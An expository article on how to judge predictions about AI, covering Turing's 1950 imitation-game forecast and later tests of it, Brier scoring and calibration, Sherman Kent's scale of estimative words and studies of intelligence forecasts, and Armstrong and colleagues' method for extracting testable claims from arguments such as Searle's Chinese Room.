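# How to assess predictions about artificial intelligence and turn vague claims into checkable ones

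## What makes a prediction checkable, and how it is scored

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) are statements about what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences. Mathematicians, philosophers, company heads and journalists have made them since the first electronic computers. They are hard to assess because many are too vague for anyone to say what would count as their coming true, and many concern dates too distant to wait for. Since the 1950s, people in weather forecasting, intelligence analysis, psychology and, more recently, computer science have developed ways to deal with both problems. These include putting numbers on words such as "likely", restating loose claims so that events can contradict them, judging forecasters before the outcome is known, and scoring old forecasts after their dates have passed. All these methods rest on a few ideas about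 what a prediction is and how to score one.

### Turing's forecast of 1950

One of the oldest predictions about artificial intelligence is also among the more precise. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and must say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He forecast that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

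The forecast comes apart into six components, and Turing settled some of them better than others.

| Component | What Turing fixed | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Digital computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) | Whether a bigger machine counts |
| Test | The imitation game, typed, with five minutes of questioning | Who plays against the machine (a woman at the start of the paper, a man later on) |
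| Threshold | At most a 70% chance of a right identification | How many games it takes to estimate that chance |
| Date | "About fifty years" | How far "about" stretches |
| Stated confidence | "I believe" | Any number |
| Judge | An "average interrogator" inside the game | Who is average, and who rules on the forecast itself |

The 70% is part of the threshold in Turing's prediction, not a measure of how sure he was, for which he gave no figure. The number can also get reversed. *Loebner competition to test computers* (1999), an article in Dartmouth College's student newspaper, The Dartmouth, had Turing predicting a 30% chance of a *correct* identification, which would be much harder for a machine to achieve.

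Turing's forecast came due in 2000, when Dartmouth hosted the Loebner contest, an annual competition for chat programs. Judges were right 91% of the time after five minutes and 93% after fifteen, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000). The philosopher James Moor, who had coordinated the event, called the forecast "disconfirmed" in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001). Shah and Warwick reported in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* (2010) that no machine at the 2008 contest misled interrogators 30% of the time either. They also noted that Turing had later moved the date to "at least in a hundred years time".

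Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran five-minute games in which each interrogator talked to a person and a program at once. When GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Without the persona, they were right 64% of the time, which meets Turing's standard of no more than 70% but fails a standard of 50%. Against ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, they were right 77% of the time, only seven points above Turing's limit. The Loebner judges had done much better than that against programs three decades newer than ELIZA, which suggests that the choice of judges and format can change the result considerably, whatever the machine.

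Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, dispute that any machine has passed. They argue that a machine passes Turing's test if the interrogator goes wrong as often with it as with a man imitating a woman, and that Turing never offered the 70% as a pass mark. They ran 37 games of each type without a time limit, and only one interrogator misidentified the machine. They used GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the rules alone do not explain the gap between the two studies. They also describe a fifteen-minute replication of the earlier study in which interrogators correctly identified GPT-5, with a persona, in 41% of games.

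So Turing was wrong about 2000, but by 2025 machines had crossed his threshold under the five-minute rule. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-405B also did well when given a persona, passing for human 56% of the time. Even at one binary digit per parameter, the model's 405 billion parameters would need hundreds of times the storage Turing specified. If the storage clause is part of the prediction, this result does not fulfil it.

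### What counts as a prediction

A prediction is a statement that rules out some possible futures, so that events could show it to be false. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and relates this definition to the philosopher Karl Popper's notion of falsifiability. Someone who accepts such a statement expects to see different things from someone who rejects it.

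By this standard, a prediction does not need a date, or even a claim that anything will happen. Armstrong and colleagues count conditional claims as predictions, such as the claim that a human-level AI will cause mass unemployment if somebody builds one that is easy to copy and cheap to run. This rules out only futures in which such a machine exists and people keep their jobs. If nobody ever builds the machine, the claim goes unscored. Impossibility claims also count, and they rule out a great deal. The conservation of energy implies that every perpetual motion machine will fail, so a single working one would refute it.

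No observation can count against an undated prediction such as "Machines will one day think", because it is compatible with any number of failures up to any date. To make it checkable, somebody has to add a deadline and say what thinking is. Turing's paper contains a claim of this kind as well as a dated one, since he says that his real question is whether "imaginable computers" would do well in the game. The dated forecast also leaves room for dispute, because Turing wrote only that it "will be possible" to program such machines. A defender could say that it was possible in 2000 and that the six Loebner entrants had simply not managed it. The wording allows this defence, though most graders would reasonably reject it.

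A prediction's accuracy is how closely it matched what happened, which nobody can measure until the outcome is known. Anyone who has to act on a forecast before then needs to judge its reliability, meaning how far to trust its source or method. Apparent reliability can be a poor guide to accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the field's founding meeting, would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time, but it proved very inaccurate. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field from outside, had much weaker credentials but turned out to be prescient.

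### Scoring a probability

Many forecasters, unlike Turing, state how sure they are. A single forecast of "a 70% chance of X by 2030" is hard to fit to the definition, because it rules out neither X nor its absence. A series of such forecasts does rule out some results. For example, if a forecaster gives a thousand events a 70% chance each and only 300 happen, the forecaster's probabilities were too high.

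The standard way to score such a series comes from the same year as Turing's paper. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was working at the US Weather Bureau, where scoring systems tempted forecasters to play the system and predict something other than what they believed. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, his score is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

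where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who was certain and wrong every time. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures run from 0 to 2, double the modern ones.)

If three forecasts are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first event happens, the gaps between forecast and outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Their squares are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which add up to 0.54, for an average of 0.18, and nearly all of that penalty comes from the 0.7 forecast.

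A score of 0.18 means little without a baseline, the score that a simple rule would get on the same questions. Giving every event a probability of 0.5 always scores 0.25, so the forecaster beat that rule. A better-informed rule would give each event a probability of one third, since one event in three happened, and would score 0.22. The forecaster beat that too, but by less. Someone who held the same opinions but rounded the probabilities to 1, 1 and 0 would have scored 0.33, which is worse than the 0.5 rule.

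A forecaster minimizes her expected Brier score, which is a penalty, by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is p but announces q, her expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. Brier told his colleagues that anyone who hoped to win by writing down only zeros and ones, without the skill to match, was "fooling nobody but himself".

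The leftover term, p(1 − p), is the expected penalty for even a perfect forecaster. It is 0.21 for an event with a true chance of 70% and about 0.01 for one with a chance of 99%. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, since a 0.15 on easy questions may reflect less skill than a 0.20 on hard ones. The baseline has to come from the same questions, and it should be harder to beat than a coin flip. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) has a set of 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, of which 29.1% resolved yes. Someone who knew only that proportion could have answered 0.29 to every question and scored about 0.21. A forecaster who scored 0.23 would have beaten the coin flip's 0.25 but shown no skill, because the score is worse than that baseline.

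Calibration is a separate check of whether events that a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts into probability ranges and found that it rained only half the time when forecasters had given a chance of 80% or more. They were overconfident at the top of the scale, and forecasters can use a table like his to correct this.

Good calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. Someone who answered 0.29 to every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but no help to anyone wanting to know *which* events would happen. Bosse and colleagues show this by splitting the Brier score into parts. It equals the calibration error, minus "refinement" (how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not), plus a term fixed by the overall share of yes outcomes. A constant answer has a refinement of zero. The best forecaster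 in their study, a language model, scored 0.013 − 0.085 + 0.206 = 0.134.

### Why one outcome says so little

An event either happens or it does not, so Bosse and colleagues liken each outcome to a single draw from a distribution that nobody sees. An event that a forecaster gave a 70% chance may still fail to happen, as three in ten such events should.

Suppose one forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.6 on questions where the true chance is 70%. When the event happens, their penalties are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster gains 0.07 on the other. When it doesn't, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.36, so she loses 0.13. Her average advantage is 0.01 per question, which is so small compared with those swings that the worse forecaster is ahead about 35% of the time after ten independent questions and about 12% of the time after a hundred. The expected gap takes roughly 320 questions to reach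 the usual threshold of statistical significance, and even then the actual gap would clear the threshold only about half the time.

In *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, Nikos Bosse (2023) tried to simulate the messier ways in which real forecasters differ. He gave one simulated forecaster the true probabilities and gave rivals the same probabilities with random noise added. A rival who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of fifty-question tournaments. With a hundred questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

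*The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in a large forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, gives a somewhat lower figure of on the order of 100 questions to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones. That many took the project nine months. The number needed depends mostly on how big a difference one hopes to detect, but ten questions are too few for almost any purpose.

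### What is peculiar to AI

The forecasters who tried out Brier's score predicted rain over six-hour periods. At four forecasts a day, they could collect 320 outcomes in eighty days, although getting that many independent outcomes would take somewhat longer because rain in one period makes rain in the next more likely. They learned of each mistake within a week. Turing died in 1954, decades before his fifty-year forecast came due. Someone who predicts AI milestones decades ahead may never see a single forecast scored, let alone enough of them to correct a habit of overconfidence.

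Repeated cases are also scarce. Brier could tell a weather forecaster with no skill to fall back on the climate record. The first human-level AI, a machine able to match people across most cognitive work, will arrive at most once, so it has no such record. Forecasters can take the outside view, which means using the record of similar events, but people then disagree about which events are similar. Asking many smaller questions about AI helps less than it seems to. Bosse assumed that questions were independent and warned that correlated ones shrink the effective sample. AI questions are probably unusually correlated, since one year of fast progress can settle dozens of them in the same direction.

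A forecast of rain is easy to check because people agree on what counts as rain. Many terms used in predictions about AI have no such agreed meaning. Researchers who disagree over whether a machine has passed the Turing test are looking at the same published results, but they disagree about the time limit, the pass mark and the machine's use of a persona. "Human-level AI" and "thinking" are even less well defined. Resolution criteria are written rules that specify what evidence, from what source and by what date, would make a prediction count as true. They can settle these disagreements if someone writes them before the outcome is known.

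Criteria written after the outcome is known are prone to hindsight bias. People who know how things turned out tend to overrate how foreseeable it was, and a grader with that knowledge can read a vague sentence to fit. Moor told The Dartmouth in 2000 that it would be "a long, long time" before any program fooled someone after a five-minute conversation. A grader in 2010 who knew the poor results of the 2008 contest would probably have marked him right. A grader who has seen the GPT-4.5 result has to decide whether twenty-five years is a long, long time, and may well decide that it is not. A partial remedy is to have someone who does not know the outcome write the criteria from the original text alone, though such a person is hard to find for a result this famous.

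## Turning words of likelihood into numbers: methods from the 1950s to the 2010s

Seven years after Turing's forecast, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions and gave each ten years to come true. Simon read them out at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on November 14, 1957, so the deadline for all four was November 1967. The text appeared as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

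| Prediction | What could settle it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| A digital computer will be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" | The name of the champion | Whether the prediction fails or lapses if the rules do bar computers |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | A published proof | How important, and with how much human help |
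| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Critics' verdicts | Which critics, how many, and how much value is "considerable" |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs | A count of theories | What counts as one theory |

The chess prediction was wrong. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match until 1997 (Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived*, 2020). Lee Daniel Crocker argued in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (1997) that Deep Blue had not earned the title even then, because its makers had built it specifically to beat Kasparov and it would probably have gone out in the qualifying rounds. His objection affects the date of the milestone but not the verdict on the prediction,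 which had failed thirty years earlier.

The music prediction is much harder to score. If one friendly critic's approval is enough, it had nearly come true before Simon made it. He told the same audience that the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was already composing music, and that "a competent judge" had found the result aesthetically interesting.

The fourth prediction shows why a grader should copy out the whole sentence. Conversable Economist quotes it only as far as "qualitative statements", and almost any theory in psychology would satisfy that shortened version. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in a chapter on Simon's work, quote the longer wording, which requires the statements to be about programs.

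In his email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again.

None of the four predictions contains a word of likelihood. Simon was "willing to make" them, which could mean that he was nearly certain or that he was willing to risk being wrong. Intelligence analysts, by contrast, qualify almost everything, and in the 1950s some of them discovered that they did not know how likely an event had to be for the qualifying words they used.

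### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US Office of National Estimates, which wrote forecasts for senior officials, concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked there, described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). The head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent answered 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him. Their answers ranged from odds of 20 to 80 in favor of an attack to odds of 80 to 20.

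No attack came in 1951. Although the board members had all signed the same sentence, their penalties on the Brier score would have ranged from 0.04 for the least worried member to 0.64 for the most worried, with Kent at 0.42.

A more serious misunderstanding followed in 1961, before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chances of success at about thirty percent but wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the Joint Chiefs' report, thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favorable.

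### Kent's scale, and whether readers shared it

Kent addressed the problem by tying a few phrases to ranges of numbers. He and a colleague, Max Foster, first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided nobody could draw distinctions that fine from intelligence data. They started over with the numbers and settled on five ranges between certainty and impossibility.

| Phrase | Central value | Margin | Resulting band |
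|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

Each band had synonyms, such as "likely" and "we believe" for "probable", and "unlikely" for "probably not". The bands left small gaps, so no phrase covered a 15% chance.

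Kent gave "possible" no number. He reserved it for things that were neither certain nor impossible and to which analysts could not give odds, and he forbade adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. He treated "may", "might" and "could" the same way. *On the Accuracy*, a later CIA article on judging old estimates, repeats the rule that such words express no judgment of probability. A grader who adopts this rule must set aside many sentences about AI. For example, "AI could cure most cancers within ten years" gives no odds, so it cannot count as a good or bad forecast, whatever happens.

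The intelligence agencies never agreed on Kent's vocabulary. He blamed colleagues he called "poets", who thought his precision was bogus, but he conceded their point that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word.

David Wark reported a survey of such expressions in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article to Kent's. In the survey, 240 intelligence analysts put percentages on 41 expressions, and 63 policy officers did the same for a shorter list. Wark counted a meaning as agreed if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten percentage points of the most common answer.

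"Probably" passed easily, with about 90% of analysts within ten points of the most common answer, 75%. "Serious possibility" failed, with only 49% of analysts near the most common answer, 60%, and a second peak elsewhere. "We believe" also failed, at 55%, although Kent had listed it as a synonym for "probable". Policy officers consistently gave lower figures than analysts, the same gap Kent had encountered in 1951. Wark could not control how people filled in the forms, and he suspected that many who disliked the idea had thrown theirs away, so real agreement may have been lower.

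Even when a strong majority agrees on what a word means, other readers can interpret it very differently. In a 1983 experiment by Ruth Beyth-Marom, interpretations of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. A published scale therefore works well when a writer has promised to follow it. Nearly everyone who makes predictions about AI has made no such promise, so someone has to find out how readers interpret their words.

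### Inferring probabilities from a text

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, turned this into a procedure.

1. Someone lists every event that the document forecasts without conditions. A written protocol keeps the wording close to the original, even where it is vague, and the researchers supply a time period if the text has none.
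2. Several readers, with the document in front of them, each write down the probability that the text conveys, whatever they personally believe. The researchers average the numbers.
3. Other people, the raters, research whether each event happened. They see neither the document nor the probabilities, so they do not know whether its authors expected the event. They may answer "I don't know".
4. The researchers score the averages as if the authors had written them.

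They tried this on fourteen documents, mostly about Iran, Iraq, South Africa and Sudan. Nine came from Stratfor, a private intelligence company, three came from the defense publisher Jane's, and two were declassified US National Intelligence Estimates. (In 2006, Stratfor had given an Iranian cleric a "fair chance" of being elected, the same phrase that had misled Kennedy.) The documents yielded 237 events.

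US analysts had written, for instance, that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the probability of this event at 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50. The raters then disagreed about whether it had happened, so the forecast went unscored.

Readers agreed more closely on most other events. The three people who read all fourteen documents had an intraclass correlation of 0.70, meaning that roughly 70% of the variation in their numbers came from differences between the events and the rest from differences between readers. The correlation was 0.62 among the six people who read the two National Intelligence Estimates. Some readers interpreted the same material as more certain than others did, with one averaging 0.71 and another 0.62.

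The outcomes were also uncertain. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. Lehner and colleagues estimate from this that each rater was right about 88% of the time. Fifty of the 237 events ended without a usable verdict.

For the other 187, the average gap between probability and outcome was 0.36, against 0.50 for someone who always answers 0.5. The gap is this large partly because analysts leave out the obvious and write mainly about what they expect to happen, so 61% of the inferred probabilities lay between 0.7 and 0.9. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average gap of 0.375 if she published only her 75% forecasts. The Brier score, calculated from the counts in the study's calibration chart, is about 0.20. Giving every event a probability of 61%, the overall frequency, would have scored 0.24, so the documents' forecasts were modestly better than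 that baseline.

Calibration was better, with an average error of 11 percentage points. Readers put the largest group, 51 events, at about 0.9, and 41 of them (80%) happened. Correcting for the raters' mistakes raises that to 84%. Either the documents' authors were somewhat overconfident or the readers inferred more confidence than the authors meant, and the method does not show which.

### When the analysts supply the numbers

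*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) avoids that ambiguity by using forecasts to which the analysts had attached their own probabilities. The forecasts come from reports that the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions, the division's fifteen analysts gave each probability on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. One forecast was that two countries were "very unlikely [1/10]" to start an offensive war within six months.

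The 1,514 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074. Someone who knew only how often the events happened would have scored 0.240. Analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their probabilities accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

The analysts' calibration was off by about 13 points, mostly because they were underconfident. Events they thought likely happened more often than they had predicted, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. When Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme, changing every 75% to 90% and every 90% to 100%, with matching changes at the low end, the error fell to under 5 points. They fitted this correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, and they advise other organizations against copying it without a track record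 of their own. Applying it to an AI company's forecasts would mean assuming that the company's staff are as underconfident as these Canadian government analysts.

The 1,514 forecasts came from a larger set of 2,315 unconditional forecasts made by the division. Analysts had given no number for 16% of the larger set, using words such as "could" or "might" instead, and about 20% of the numbered forecasts had outcomes too ambiguous to call. Mandel and Barnes tested the effect of leaving these forecasts out. Giving partial or even scores to the ambiguous outcomes raised the Brier score to 0.090, and treating the unnumbered forecasts as 50% raised it to 0.097, still far below the baseline.

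The Canadian and American questions differ too much for the Canadians' 0.074 and the 0.20 from the American documents to show that the Canadians were better. The Canadian reports included many safe predictions, such as that there would be no war in the next six months, which a summary for busy readers would probably leave out. Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions explain the underconfidence, since the analysts were more underconfident on the harder ones. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, also found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' skill.

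The follow-up used 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words and researchers had translated into numbers. It again found good calibration and underconfidence. This result alone would prove little about the analysts, because a conversion table that sets "likely" at 75% will make them look underconfident if they meant 85%. But the earlier study found the same pattern using the analysts' own numbers, so a faulty table is a less plausible explanation.

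### One sentence, five readers

Suppose a company head says that "AI will probably do X by 2030", and written criteria already define X. Five people read the sentence and each put a number on "probably". The numbers below are invented, but they stay within the 50–90% range that Wark reported for the word.

| | Inferred probability | Penalty if X happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
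| Reader 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Reader 2 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Reader 3 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Reader 4 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Reader 5 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Average reading | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The penalty varies across readers by 0.19 if X happens and by 0.51 if it does not. All five readers would still give the company head a better score than the 0.25 for a coin flip if X happens, and a worse one if it does not.

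"Serious possibility" has no such core. Answers in Wark's survey ran from 25% to 95%. If the event happens, a reader who takes the phrase to mean 25% gives the forecast a penalty of 0.56, and one who takes it to mean 95% gives almost none. If the event doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.06 and 0.90. Whether the forecast counts as good or bad depends on how the reader interprets the phrase, so a grader should probably decline to score it.

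Averaging the readings before scoring also slightly lowers the author's penalty. The average reading in the table earns a penalty of 0.08 or 0.50, depending on the outcome, while the five separate penalties average 0.10 or 0.52. The difference always equals the variance of the readings, so it is largest for the vaguest phrases. With just two readers, at 0.25 and 0.95, it would be 0.12. Graders can keep vague writers from benefiting unnoticed by publishing every reading along with the average.

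### Whose number is it?

One could object that the reader, rather than the speaker, supplies the inferred probability. The company head may have meant 95% or had no number in mind, and a reader who expects X to happen may take "probably" to mean a higher probability than a skeptic would.

There is some evidence for this. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* comments on a 2018 study in which people inferred probabilities from intelligence reports and also gave their own. The two sets of probabilities correlated strongly, and the commentary questions whether the inferred ones captured what the reports implied. But the inferred probabilities could be accurate and still correlate with readers' own, because a persuasive report moves its readers' opinions towards its conclusions. Collecting readers' own probabilities before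 they saw the report would help to distinguish these explanations.

Knowledge of the outcome could distort the readings even more. Lehner and colleagues tested for this by comparing eleven documents that people read years after the events with three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 that they read near the start of that year. If hindsight had distorted the readings, the older documents should have looked more accurate, but calibration was about the same, and the 2011 forecasts better distinguished events that happened from those that didn't. This is only weak evidence against a hindsight effect, because the documents were different and the 2011 result depends heavily on one forecast on Sudan, for which readers gave an average probability of under 8% to fourteen events that never happened. Lehner and colleagues recommend including some readers who know nothing about the subject, though such readers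 may be hard to find for a famous prediction about AI.

The objection is partly right. An inferred probability measures how readers understand a sentence, and those readers are the people who act on it. A forecaster who writes "probably" and means 95% misinforms readers who take the word to mean less. Inferred numbers can therefore support a claim that a document was a good or bad guide, but not a claim that its author was privately overconfident. Comparisons between two authors are safer if the same people read both, because a reader who tends to infer too much certainty will do so for both authors.

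If one author has made enough predictions, a grader can collect every one in which she wrote "probably" and count how many came true, instead of relying on the numbers readers assign to the word. If 85 out of 100 did, readers can use that rate as a rough guide to the word in her next article. But few people have made that many dated predictions about AI.

It is simpler for authors to write the number themselves. The Canadian analysts did so for years, but their division left the numbers out of its finished reports, so the officials who received the reports still had to guess what "likely" meant.

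## The 2014 toolbox: extracting testable claims and exposing assumptions

Readers can put a number on "probably" only if they know what the writer expects to happen. Philosophers writing about AI often leave this unclear. They argue that no machine could ever understand anything, or that any sufficiently clever machine would try to protect itself, but give no date or test. Armstrong and colleagues wanted to make such claims testable because warnings that AI could be dangerous are themselves predictions, and people need to know how far to rely on them.

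Their 2014 paper therefore offers a "toolbox" for judging predictions whose outcome nobody knows yet, as well as grading old ones. It includes ways to find the falsifiable claim in a text, expose the assumptions behind it, connect it with whatever evidence exists, and decide how far to trust the person who made it.

They tried the tools on five famous predictions. A reader of the preprint objected that fame biases the sample, because people remember experts who were spectacularly wrong and outsiders who turned out to be right. Replying online, Armstrong called this a "very valid point" but added that overconfidence also appears in samples not selected for fame, such as conference polls. The tools "provide only weak evidence", according to the paper itself, and they can favor the wrong predictor, as the Dartmouth and Dreyfus cases showed.

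### Four types of prediction and six ways of making one

Armstrong and colleagues first sort predictions by what they claim. A *timeline* gives a date for a milestone, as when Josh Hall wrote in 2011 that AIs would be replacing scientists within a decade. A *scenario* is a claim that certain conditions will lead to a particular result, as in the earlier example of mass unemployment caused by cheap, easily copied AI. A *plan* is a claim that a course of action would succeed, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. The last type, *issues and metastatements*, covers obstacles, impossibility claims and general statements about AI. It includes the physicist David Deutsch's claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

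A prediction's type affects what a grader has to wait for before scoring it. A timeline fails if the predicted event hasn't happened by a known date. A plan fails only if someone carries it out competently and it doesn't work, so a plan that nobody funds is never scored. Deutsch's claim would fail if somebody built an AI without the new epistemology, though people would probably then argue about whether the builders had discovered it by accident.

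The second classification concerns how the predictor got there.

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Works forward from the facts that supposedly produce the outcome | Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Time and Chaos", which claims to explain the pace of both evolution and technology |
| Non-causal model | Extends a trend without explaining it | Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer capacity |
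| Outside view | Groups the case with others that look similar | AI will advance exponentially because transistor counts, hard drives and pixels per dollar did |
| Philosophical argument | Reasons from concepts or theorems | John Lucas's claim that Gödel's theorem rules out AI |
| Expert judgement | Relies on the trained sense of people in the field | The Dartmouth proposal |
| Non-expert judgement | Relies on outsiders, or on experts outside their own field | Dreyfus in 1965 |

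Most predictions mix several methods. For example, a forecaster might say that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power, and use Moore's law to estimate the year. Only the year comes from the trend, while the claim that processing power is all that is missing is the forecaster's own judgement, which data on transistors can't support.

### Extracting a claim that events could refute

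Extraction means restating a loose claim as one or more predictions that people can check. The advice in the 2014 paper amounts to this procedure:

1. Ask what someone who accepts the argument should expect to see that someone who rejects it should not.
2. If the stated conclusion rules out nothing, look at the intuitions that make it attractive and ask what they rule out.
3. Write down the most reasonable falsifiable version.
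4. Compare it with the original and note how much weaker it has become.
5. Only then ask whether it is true.

The third step is the easiest to abuse. Armstrong and colleagues cite Schopenhauer's satirical manual on winning arguments, whose first tricks are to stretch an opponent's claim as far as possible and to shrink one's own. A grader who dislikes an author can stretch the author's claim in the same way and say they are only clarifying it. One safeguard would be to have a supporter and an opponent of the argument each write a version of it before either looks at the evidence.

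*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which contains an earlier version of the toolbox, applies the procedure to an essay that seems to predict nothing. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that bats have mental states but that humans can never understand what it is like to have them. Suppose someone raised a bat's intelligence and worked out a common language with it. If Nagel is right, they would at some point be unable to convey to each other what their experiences felt like. Nobody can run this test, but Nagel's supporters and critics should expect different results.

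Lucas's 1961 argument is harder to turn into a prediction. It starts from Gödel's theorem, which concerns formal systems, meaning sets of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. In any such system that contains arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "there is no proof of G in this system". A consistent system cannot prove G, because it would then contradict itself, so G is true. Humans can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, while a machine that works by the system's rules supposedly cannot. Lucas concluded that AI is impossible.

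That prediction sets no limit on what machines can do, though it looks very strong. A machine could outperform every scientist alive and still, by Lucas's standard, fail to recognize the truth of its own Gödel sentence. So the grader turns to the intuition behind the argument, which seems to be that self-reference causes trouble for machines. Armstrong and colleagues extract the prediction "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs", which is far weaker than "AI is impossible" and more likely to be true. It can't be graded yet because it has no date and doesn't define "advanced" or "problem". A defender could count a single program that gets stuck on a paradox as confirmation.

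Extraction can also show that an impressive argument yields almost no predictions. In a 2009 collection on the Turing test, Bruce Edmonds based an argument on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. Roughly, these show that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose a rule such as "repeat the last digit" or "switch to the other digit" has to predict the third digit of a string of 0s and 1s from the first two. Every such rule is right for exactly four of the eight possible strings, because each opening pair can be followed by either digit and the rule picks only one.

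Edmonds concluded that there can be no universal intelligence, one that outperforms all others in every circumstance. This is compatible with a machine that beats every human in every situation a human will ever encounter, because the circumstances include an enormous number that never arise. Similarly, the average over eight strings includes patterns that a real source of digits might never produce. An AI enthusiast and a skeptic could both accept the argument without changing what they expect to see.

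### Three predictions from the Chinese Room

In his 1980 Chinese Room argument, the philosopher John Searle imagined a program that converses in Chinese as well as a person does. He then imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room and carrying out the program's instructions by hand. The people outside get perfect replies, yet Searle understands none of the conversation, and nobody else is in the room to understand it. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good its output.

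People who accept this should expect exactly the same behavior from machines as people who reject it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore extracted three predictions from the intuitions and side arguments in Searle's paper.

| Extracted prediction | What it comes from | Verdict in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical progress on the gap between syntax (manipulating symbols) and semantics (grasping their meaning) may help people design better AIs | Searle's attack on John McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs | Correct |
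| Supporters of "good old-fashioned AI", based on logic and symbols, wrongly credit their programs with understanding and will not succeed that way | Searle's criticisms of the AI research of his time | Correct |
| Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the mind's functions | Searle's view that brains understand and formal programs do not | Too early to judge |

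The second prediction is the most concrete. SHRDLU, a 1971 program, had a vocabulary that included "red", "block" and "pick up", and responded sensibly to "pick up a big red block". On this reading of Searle, the labels misled researchers into thinking the program grasped the concepts, when it could not have applied them in a more general setting. Researchers did move away from the symbolic approach after the 1980s. Armstrong and colleagues say this vindicates Searle's sense that the early designers were missing something, but not his argument.

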